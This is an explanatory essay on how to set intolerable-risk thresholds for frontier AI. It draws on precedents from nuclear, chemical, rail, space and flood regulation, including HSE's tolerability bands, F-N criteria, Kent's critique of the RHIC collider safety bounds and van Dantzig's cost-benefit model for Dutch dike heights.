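# Setting thresholds for intolerable catastrophic risk with cost-benefit and break-even analysis

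## What is an intolerable-risk threshold, and how could one be chosen?

An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk above which an activity should not go ahead unless someone first reduces the risk. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and shipping have used such limits for decades. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments that extend the idea to frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies must set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

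The companies also promised to monitor how close their models come to the thresholds and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title (2024). At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they also intended to define thresholds (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

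The commitments made in Seoul don't specify a level of intolerable risk or a method for finding one. They allow thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which a company deploys the model, or other factors. A company that wants to keep its promise therefore has to choose a threshold and give reasons for it.

### The quantities involved

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, put it as "the chance and the consequences taken together" in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the general public that it revised in 1992. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If an activity could go wrong in several ways, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on in a year, and losses L₁, L₂ and so on, then:

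Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

HSE used "detriment" to mean a cost multiplied by its probability. For a major accident, it said the cost would have to include the lives lost, the emergency response, the wrecked plant and unusable land, and the shock to social and political life. It conceded that such a sum "would obviously beg many questions".

One of those questions is how to measure deaths and money in the same units. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 100,000 residents of a town would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small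 changes in risk, not the worth of any particular resident's life.

Suppose this imaginary town also has a chemical plant, which could have two kinds of accident. A leak has a 1 in 100 chance each year and would kill two people. A large release has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year and would kill 1,000. Expected deaths are (0.01 × 2) + (0.00001 × 1,000) = 0.03 a year, and the expected loss from deaths alone is $300,000 a year. The owner then proposes a second storage tank, which would double the chance of the large release.

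| Measure, per year | Plant today | With second tank | Added by the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss | $300,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Individual risk (average resident's chance of death) | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Societal risk (chance of 100 or more deaths at once) | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

With the tank in place, the plant's total risk is 0.04 expected deaths a year. The decision to build the tank adds 0.01 of that, which is its marginal risk. A plant could meet a limit on total risk but exceed a limit on marginal risk, or the reverse.

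Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies. The average in the table doesn't show the higher risk to a household at the plant's fence, and regulators usually calculate individual risk for someone in that position. HSE gave the example of hang-gliding, where a national average would be meaningless because hardly anyone does it. Societal risk concerns single events that kill many people. HSE observed that the public takes one such event more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because it also brings disruption and questions of responsibility. Expected loss doesn't reflect this difference. In the town as it stands, the leak contributes twice as many expected deaths as the large release, though few residents would worry much about the leak.

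Marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline, and for AI the baseline is hard to choose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. The baseline could be a world without AI, the world with today's models, or the world with whatever competitors will release next. If it includes competitors' next releases, each company could behave recklessly on the ground that its competitors will.

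### Intolerable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

Britain's scheme for sorting risks into three bands grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. An acceptable risk is one they would take "pretty well as it is".

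For a member of the public, the bands rest on the yearly chance of death from a large industrial plant:

- Above 1 in 10,000, the risk is intolerable, and no ordinary circumstances justify it.
- Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a test that British safety lawyers shorten to ALARP.
- Below 1 in 1,000,000, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not press for more.

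The ALARP test is weighted towards safety. An ordinary cost-benefit test justifies spending up to $100,000 a year on a precaution that avoids $100,000 of expected loss a year. An operator just under the intolerable line must keep spending past that point, until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator near the bottom of the middle band may not need to spend anything.

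HSE chose the figures by comparison and judgement. It set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, the most that substantial groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily accepted. It thought the limit for the public, who had not taken a job at the plant, had to be at least ten times stricter. That gave 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower line of 1 in 1,000,000 was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not make people change how they live. HSE offered no calculation for the factor of ten, and others disagreed about the result. Michael Barnes QC, who led the inquiry into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for industry at large and adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly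 because a new station could meet it.

The bands have lasted despite pressure for change. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, restates both public limits in its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). A taskforce had called for a review of guidance on tolerable risk, and in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR presented the draft as progress in its response to that taskforce. ONR took comments until 18 September and expects to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

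ONR has a separate measure for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, with an upper line of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower line of 1 in 10 million. If the imaginary plant were nuclear, the average resident's risk of 4 in 10 million would be well inside the broadly acceptable band, but with the second tank, the chance of a mass-casualty release would be twice the upper line for such accidents.

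Under the ONR draft, even an existing installation above the upper threshold may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable step would cut the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk. The framework guides inspectors on where to focus and when to consider enforcement, but it has no legal status of its own.

### Thresholds on risk, capability and compute

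AI companies and lawmakers often use the word "threshold" for things other than a level of risk. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as being able to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues rank the three in one order by how close they come to harm and in the reverse order by how easy they are to measure. Compute is easy to count but a very poor proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy, but harm also depends on how many malicious people have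 access to the model and how well society has prepared. Risk estimates address harm directly but are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter and basing most decisions on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds helping to determine where the capability thresholds are set. Someone still has to choose an acceptable level of risk, because the capability thresholds are calibrated against it.

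### Three ways to choose a level

Before choosing a level, a regulator has to decide what the limit covers. A limit on deaths from biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit on deaths from all AI-enabled attacks, because it covers only part of the total risk. The regulator also has to choose a time period, since a limit that counts only harm within 12 months would miss harm from a weapon that takes several years to build. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have chosen the level itself in three main ways.

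A regulator can use **revealed preferences**, inferring what risks people will accept from the risks they already run. HSE set its worker limit this way. But people accept very different levels of risk. In HSE's comparison, someone who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend runs about a 1 in 100 chance of death a year, while the general risk from a gas fire or explosion at home is about 1 in 1,000,000. Someone has to decide which of these the activity in question resembles. The climber also chose the risk and enjoys the climbing, whereas people living near a power plant may bear its risk while others use the electricity. HSE noted that people demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them, but how much lower is a judgement, and HSE chose a factor of ten.

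**Other industries' limits.** A regulator can also adopt a limit used in another industry. Koessler and colleagues report that most regulators seem to have done this, and that many have ended up with the same limit for individual risk, 1 in 1,000,000 a year. This agreement is weaker evidence for the figure than it looks, because regulators who copy one another will agree whether or not the first was right. They disagree widely about accidents that kill many people, and their limits for an event with 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of up to 100,000. A regulator must also decide which industry to copy. American nuclear regulators compared their plants with coal, the competing source of electricity. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent, since its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

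**Cost-benefit analysis** is the remaining way to set a threshold. It compares all the gains and losses in one unit, usually money, and derives the limit from the comparison. Few regulators have done this systematically. The main exception that Koessler and colleagues found is shipping, where regulators worked out how much social benefit should accompany each expected death. But they took that ratio from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and estimated the benefits from company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

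The comparison also requires three judgments that cannot be settled by calculation. A regulator must decide how to weigh harms against benefits that differ in kind and often go to different people. It must decide how far the cost of safeguards should count; the British scheme ignores cost above the top line and considers it below. It must also decide whether it is worse to stop something safe or to permit something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues think the margin of safety should grow with how large and irreversible the harm would be. The size of that margin will matter a great deal if, as Raman and colleagues warn, estimates for rare or novel catastrophes yield "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line.

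HSE raised a deeper objection to relying on cost-benefit analysis alone in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. A pure comparison of costs and benefits puts no upper bound on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. HSE held that society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". It therefore bases the top band on the idea that every person has a right to a certain level of protection, and relies mainly on costs and benefits in the lower bands. Koessler and colleagues accept that benefits may be irrelevant when a regulator applies a ceiling to a particular case, but they insist that benefits should always count when it sets the ceiling. In their view, greater benefits justify a higher ceiling, so a developer who expects enormous benefits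 from AI has an argument for accepting more risk.

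## Can a limit be derived from the total risk people already accept?

A regulator who can't put a value on the benefits of a new technology could start from the risks that people already live with. The regulator adds up those risks, picks a fraction of the total as a tolerable addition, and divides that allowance among the activities that will use it:

Allowance per source = existing risk × tolerable fraction ÷ number of sources

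Suppose each resident of the imaginary town of 100,000 people has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident in any year, which makes 50 expected accidental deaths a year. If the council lets new industry add 0.1% to that, the allowance is 0.05 expected deaths a year. The chemical plant causes 0.03, or 0.04 with the second tank, so its owner may build the tank. But if an identical plant opens across town and the council splits the allowance equally, each plant may cause only 0.025. The original plant would then exceed its limit even without the second tank, although the risk it creates hasn't changed.

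This method is attractive largely because it requires no prices, but it does require evidence that the residents accept those 50 deaths, a reason for choosing 0.1%, and a rule for counting plants.

### What behaviour reveals

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out from accident records what risks Americans accepted. He compared the risk of death in various activities with an estimate of their benefits. He assumed that the records would show consistent patterns and that people's preferences would last long enough to guide later decisions. Starr drew three tentative conclusions:

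- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk they accept rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk.
- People seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

If these patterns held, a regulator could estimate the benefit of a new technology and read the acceptable risk off a graph. Otway and Cohen (1975) tested this in *Revealed Preferences* by fitting new curves to Starr's data. They found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities, so doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, risk rose with the sixth power, so the same doubling would justify 64 times the risk. The two curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

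The data were too thin to support any of these curves. Starr's line for involuntary risks had four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so Otway and Cohen dropped that point, leaving three. The positions of those three depended on debatable estimates. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that valuing it by the industry's own output would give only about $100. Starr had also found a cubic relationship between miners' wages and their accident rates. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work, leaving only the pay for danger, the relationship became almost a straight line.

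Otway and Cohen didn't dismiss the whole approach. Records of real decisions avoid the artificiality of hypothetical questions, and the two agreed that people's control over a risk affects whether they accept it. They also noted that Starr had properly qualified his results, though later writers often dropped the caveats. But Starr's factor of 1,000 is a poor basis for a limit, and far from the factor of ten that HSE chose.

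Better data still wouldn't show whether the risks people have accepted are acceptable. Accident records show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought an activity was or what else they could have done. Starr observed that the risk of driving had settled near the risk from disease as car travel became almost universal, and he thought this probably reflected a true social judgement. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold. Many people may have started driving simply because they could afford a car.

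People can also run a risk without knowing about it. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) recounts that Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have called off the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Whatever the true risk was, the world's population could not have consented to it, because almost nobody knew that the question had come up. A magazine published Compton's figure in 1959 without causing controversy, but a lack of objections 14 years after the tests doesn't amount to consent.

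### A small fraction of existing risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead set safety goals for power plants relative to background risk. A plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risks of early death and of death from cancer, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of limits from many industries. For example, if someone near the plant already has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, the plant should add less than 1 in 2 million. In the 1983 version of the goals, the NRC considered individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles, as Koessler and colleagues report.

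This approach assumes only that adding one part in a thousand to the risks people already run would make little difference to anyone's life, whether or not they are content with those risks. That seems reasonable for one person near one plant, but less so for a whole population. Kent imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the danger. Its managers could truthfully say that those deaths were a small share of all deaths, but few people would accept that as a defence.

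A limit tied to background risk also loosens as background risk rises. A country with deadly roads could permit more dangerous reactors than a country with safe roads, even though its people have more reason to want less danger. And if a regulator updates the background regularly, the harm from last year's plants becomes part of the baseline for next year's. A limit that compares each AI model with existing models would drift in the same way. The NRC's goals have avoided this drift, perhaps by accident. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* notes that the absolute figures in use still come from American death rates in the 1980s. They no longer represent 0.1% of the risk that Americans face.

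A regulator would also have to divide the allowed risk among plants. If ten plants each add 0.1% to the risk of the same residents, together they add 1%. The regulator could set a combined limit of 0.1% and give each plant a tenth of it, but an equal split would treat a small plant like a large one and encourage owners to register one plant as two. Dividing the allowance by each plant's usefulness, or by how expensive it would be to make safer, would require weighing the costs and benefits that this method was supposed to avoid.

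American space regulators have tried both separate and combined limits. They used to limit the risk per launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, partly to simplify licensing. This raised the total allowed risk only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million. But a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris, and almost none from gas or blast, would have failed under the old rule and would pass under the new one, even though the danger to people living near the launch site is the same.

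### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Some regulators also divide the allowance by the size of the accident. An F-N criterion limits how often accidents may kill N or more people, where F is the yearly frequency and N the number of deaths. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories recommended two such lines for carrying natural gas by rail:

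Unacceptable if F is above 10⁻³ ÷ N a year

Acceptable if F is below 10⁻⁵ ÷ N a year

The ALARP test applies to risks between the two lines. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the formulas put the lines at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, the same figures that ONR uses for British nuclear sites.

With these lines, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Some regulators want a steeper line, to give extra weight to the largest disasters. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents is 10⁻⁵ a year for 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths requires accidents to be 100 times rarer.

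Whatever their slope, F-N criteria can rank risks in odd ways, as Evans and Verlander noted in 1997. Suppose a hypothetical depot can have only one kind of accident, which would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 12 in a million. A refinery can have four kinds, which would kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, with yearly chances of 800, 80, 8 and 0.8 in a million respectively. The table compares both sites with the upper line recommended for rail.

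| Deaths in one accident | Highest permitted chance (per million, per year) | Depot | Refinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1,000 | 12 | 889 |
| 10 or more | 100 | 12 | 89 |
| 100 or more | 10 | **12** | 8.8 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths per year | no limit | 0.0012 | 0.0032 |

The depot fails because it crosses the line at one point. The refinery passes, although it causes nearly three times as many expected deaths and could kill 1,000 people at once. Because the refinery is still in the middle band, its owner has to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk, but the regulator would let it operate while closing the safer depot.

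The result also depends on where one source ends and the next begins. A Dutch method for assessing transport risk calculates the risk per kilometre of a route. The Sandia researchers advised against this for American railways, because a long route could pass and a short one fail even if both caused the same expected number of deaths. They recommended applying the limit to the whole route. This solves that problem but gives a company a reason to present one long route as several short ones.

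### How far existing limits differ

Regulators who start from accepted risk often arrive at very different limits. In the table below, the figures for core damage (serious damage to a reactor's fuel) come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The others come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
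| US nuclear power | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| French nuclear power | Core damage | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1,000 deaths | 10⁻⁹ per year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ per year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ per year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

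Many of these figures can't be compared directly. The aviation limit is numerically 100,000 times lower than the American limit for core damage, but it applies to a single hour of flight rather than a year of reactor operation. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year could average one such failure every 100 years and stay within the limit. Core damage also doesn't necessarily kill anyone. Sources even disagree about the American limit for a large release of radioactivity. Behrens and Özcan give it as 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, while *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives 10⁻⁵.

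The British and Swiss figures look more comparable, because both concern 1,000 deaths in a year. They are the extremes of the 100,000-fold spread in regulators' limits for such accidents. Some of that gap may arise because a transport limit could apply to a great many journeys and an installation limit to one site. But British regulators also disagree with each other. The British transport limit allows accidents that are ten times as deadly as those in ONR's nuclear limit and happen ten times as often.

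Benefits may explain some of the remaining difference. Behrens and Özcan looked at nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its risks when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The limit for an airliner therefore already reflects a judgement about the value of flying, and a regulator who applies that limit to another technology also adopts that judgement.

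### A limit on destroying the Earth

Kent extended the comparison with existing limits to an accident that would kill everyone. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began its experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, some people worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter, grow, and eventually consume the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen, but they also looked for evidence that didn't rely entirely on theory.

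A panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used evidence from stars to estimate the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and if those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter, the strangelets would destroy stars. From the observed rate of supernovae, the panel calculated that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. It called this bound safe and stringent and said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

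Kent objected that this was a misreading of the panel's own result. A period of 500 million years contains 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, one of those runs would be expected to destroy the Earth. He then multiplied the bound by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ people = 120 expected deaths

A second group of physicists had used the survival of the Moon to calculate bounds between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵, depending on their assumptions. The weakest bound allows 60,000 expected deaths.

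Kent did not predict that RHIC would kill 120 people. The true risk could be zero, and would be if current theory was right. But the physicists had said the bound was reassuring enough by itself. Kent thought the way to test that claim was to ask whether anyone would run RHIC if the risk were known to equal the bound.

The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. Kent defended the multiplication by assuming that society regards N deaths as at least N times as bad as one, and that it doesn't prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size. On these assumptions, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of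 deaths below about ten.

To find a stricter limit, he turned to British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board, which advised on radiation safety, wanted operators of disposal sites to keep reducing the risk until it was below 10⁻⁶ a year. Kent assumed that a typical accident at such a site would kill about five people. Killing the whole population would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower:

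10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent argued that the acceptable risk must be far below even this figure, because people are averse to very large losses and because the calculation counts only those alive today. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living 100 years, a catastrophe now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive, and counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He called this part of the calculation crude and open to dispute, since it depends on how much weight people give to lives that may never begin.

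Kent's result depends heavily on the policy he started from. The Board's outer limit of 10⁻⁵ would have given 10⁻¹⁴. Scaling up the level of risk that British transport regulators call unacceptable would have given about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, and the equivalent Swiss figure would have given about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. His method does not reduce the disagreement between regulators when it extends their limits to the end of the world.

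Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, called the asteroid test. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Some people might survive the impact, so the yearly risk of extinction is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. Under this test, an experiment is acceptable if its risk is below that. The CERN panel's bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it would fail a limit of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of two. The tightest bound from the Moon would pass easily, but would still be 2,000 times too high for Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

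Kent admitted that many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable, but he thought an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, even a much smaller one. He also pointed out that asteroid impacts may be avoidable, since engineers were already considering ways to deflect asteroids.

### What defenders can say

Many of these objections apply most strongly to calculating an exact limit from existing risk. Comparing a proposed limit with existing risk can still show that the limit is badly out of line. Kent's argument against the CERN panel uses existing risk this way. A reader can reject both 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²² and still agree that calling an experiment with 120 expected deaths "safe" isn't enough to justify it. Kent thought such comparisons were indispensable for exposing inconsistencies of this kind, but he didn't think they could settle policy by themselves.

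Setting a limit in advance is also useful, even if the number is partly arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues argue that it stops companies from deciding a risk is acceptable after they have seen the estimate. RHIC shows what can happen without one. The group that studied the Moon first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the group tightened its calculations, withdrew the description, and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper.

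A shared limit can also help regulators spend money on safety more consistently. If they measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, they can see when they are demanding far more protection against one than another. Koessler and colleagues note that risk estimates would provide this benefit even without a threshold.

Critics told Kent that a limit like his would stop far more than particle physics. He replied that nobody had yet identified the activities it would make impossible, and that physicists could have tightened RHIC's bounds considerably with more research before running it at full power. He accepted that the limit would need to change if it proved impossible to apply consistently. His answer is fair for RHIC, where the main drawback was delay, but less persuasive for a technology that might save many lives.

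The same critics complained that Kent had counted the risks and ignored the benefits. Kent thought this only partly fair. People who would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people have already considered what physics might gain from it. The objection is stronger against the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, which he took from waste disposal. RHIC might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. Kent conceded that a cost-benefit analysis might therefore support a looser limit. But supporters of a looser limit would have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, whereas RHIC's defenders had told the public that the risk was negligible.

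## How can cost-benefit analysis produce a limit on risk?

The claim that an activity's benefits justify its dangers could be based on either of two calculations. One shows whether the activity is worth running, and the other shows how much to spend on making it safer. Both give a maximum probability of disaster, but for the same activity one maximum can be hundreds of times the other, and exceeding them has different consequences.

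### Whether to run the risk

Suppose an activity brings a yearly benefit B, after its ordinary costs, and has a probability p each year of an accident that would cause a loss L. On average, the activity gains more than it loses if B is greater than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives a limit on the probability:

Run the activity only if p < B ÷ L

The owner of the chemical plant in the imaginary town expects the second tank to earn $500,000 a year. A large release would kill 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion at $10 million per statistical life. The expected loss equals the earnings when the chance of a release is $500,000 ÷ $10 billion, or 1 in 20,000 a year, so that is the limit. The tank adds a chance of 1 in 100,000, which is well below the limit.

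The limit depends on what the owner would do without the tank. If the owner could earn $450,000 of that money through more frequent deliveries, with no extra danger, the tank's benefit is only the remaining $50,000. The limit drops to 1 in 200,000, and the tank's risk exceeds it. A company that counts the whole value of its product as the benefit of one risky way of making it will get a limit that is far too loose.

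The ratio B ÷ L is useful even when nobody knows p, because it is the break-even probability at which the tank stops being worthwhile. It is harder to use when the loss approaches the size of the whole economy.

Even with good figures, a council that relied on this rule alone would miss cheap ways to make the tank safer. Suppose a valve costing $30,000 a year would halve the added chance of a release from the tank. The valve would avoid $50,000 of expected loss a year, so the town would be $20,000 a year better off. But the tank passes without the valve, so the owner has no reason to fit one.

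### How much protection to buy

On 1 February 1953 the sea flooded the south-west of the Netherlands, broke the dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a Delta Committee, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. Dutch engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But statistical work from 1939 onwards had found no practical upper limit to flood height, so any dike would leave some risk. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked for the dike height that would minimise the combined cost of dikes and floods.

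In his simplest version, water that rises above the dike destroys everything in the polder, the low-lying land behind it. The yearly probability of such a flood falls exponentially as the dike rises:

p = p₀e^(−ah)

Here p₀ is today's probability, h is the number of metres added, and a describes how quickly higher floods become rarer. If a flood costs L, the expected loss is pL every year. A fund of pL ÷ d, earning interest at a rate d, could pay that amount indefinitely. If each metre of dike costs k, then apart from the fixed cost of starting work:

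Total cost = kh + pL ÷ d

Building higher costs k per metre and shrinks the fund by apL ÷ d per metre. The work is worth continuing until these are equal, which gives:

Best flood probability = kd ÷ (aL)

In an illustrative polder, a metre of dike costs €100 million, the discount rate is 4%, a is 3 per metre, and a flood would cost €20 billion. The best flood probability is then (€100 million × 0.04) ÷ (3 × €20 billion), or about 1 in 15,000 a year. This value of a is realistic, since van Dantzig's estimates for Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, imply that floods become ten times rarer with every 75 cm of height.

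The builders should stop at the finished dike's height because adding another centimetre would cost as much as it saves. The extra centimetre would cost €1 million, or €40,000 a year in interest. It would make floods 3% less frequent, which would reduce the expected loss of €1.33 million a year by about €40,000.

The best flood probability doesn't depend on today's probability, p₀. A polder with poor dikes needs more building than one with good dikes, but both should end up equally safe. The expected loss that remains, kd ÷ a, doesn't depend on L, the loss from a flood. If a flood would cost twice as much, the best probability halves, which takes only another 23 cm of dike, and the expected loss stays at €1.33 million a year.

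The B ÷ L rule gives a very different limit for this polder. If the land produces €1 billion a year, it is worth occupying at any flood probability below 1 in 20. At a flood probability of 1 in 1,000, people should certainly stay, but the dikes are much too low. Floods would cause losses of €20 million a year on average, and raising the dikes another 90 cm would avoid nearly €19 million of that at a cost of €3.6 million a year in interest.

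### What van Dantzig could not calculate

Van Dantzig thought many of his inputs were little more than rough estimates. The discount rate was especially troublesome. Halving it from 4% to 2% would tighten the illustrative limit to 1 in 30,000. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at "a rather haphazardly chosen moment". He also doubted whether expected loss was the right thing to minimise. An average is a natural guide for someone who faces many similar gambles, but a country doesn't face many floods of this size.

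To be safe, he also set every input to its most pessimistic reasonable value, which gave a dike height of 6.73 metres. He thought this combination too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 metres. The 73 cm difference is small for a builder, but at Hook of Holland it changes the chance of a flood by a factor of about nine. A formula can therefore be good enough for choosing a dike's height and still leave the limit on risk very uncertain.

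He had no good figure for the monetary value of a human life. The state spent very different amounts per life on railway crossings, factories and roads, and he saw no reason to treat the average as a norm. Any value per life that seemed acceptable would barely raise the height of the dikes. He also thought people would pay a multiple of the expected damage to avoid the disorder and shock of a flood. He proposed multiplying the material loss by a factor that covered both the lives lost and this wish to avoid disorder and shock, and he used a factor of two in his own pessimistic estimate. He wrote that the responsible authorities had to choose the factor because mathematics, statistics and economics couldn't determine it.

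### From one dike to a national standard

The Delta Committee recommended a less strict limit than the calculated one. For Central Holland, the most valuable and populous area, the optimal flood probability was calculated to be 1 in 125,000 a year, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The committee recommended 1 in 10,000 because it regarded the calculation as very uncertain, assumed that the dikes would have some extra strength, and expected a flood to do less than the maximum damage.

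*Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) explains that most other areas got their standards without a full cost-benefit calculation. The first Delta Committee set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing potential damage with that in Central Holland, ignoring how much the dikes would cost. In 1993 another committee considered only two levels for the rivers, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had damaged the environment there. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, again without comparing costs and benefits.

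By then, the economist Carel Eijgenraam had found a mistake in van Dantzig's solution, which restored the same flood probability each time a dike was raised. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) showed that flood probability should fall as the economy grows, because each flood would destroy more. Under some conditions, the best plan keeps the expected loss within a fixed range. Because starting work on a dike is expensive, occasional large improvements cost less than small annual ones. Flood risk then rises gradually between improvements as the climate changes, and drops sharply after each one.

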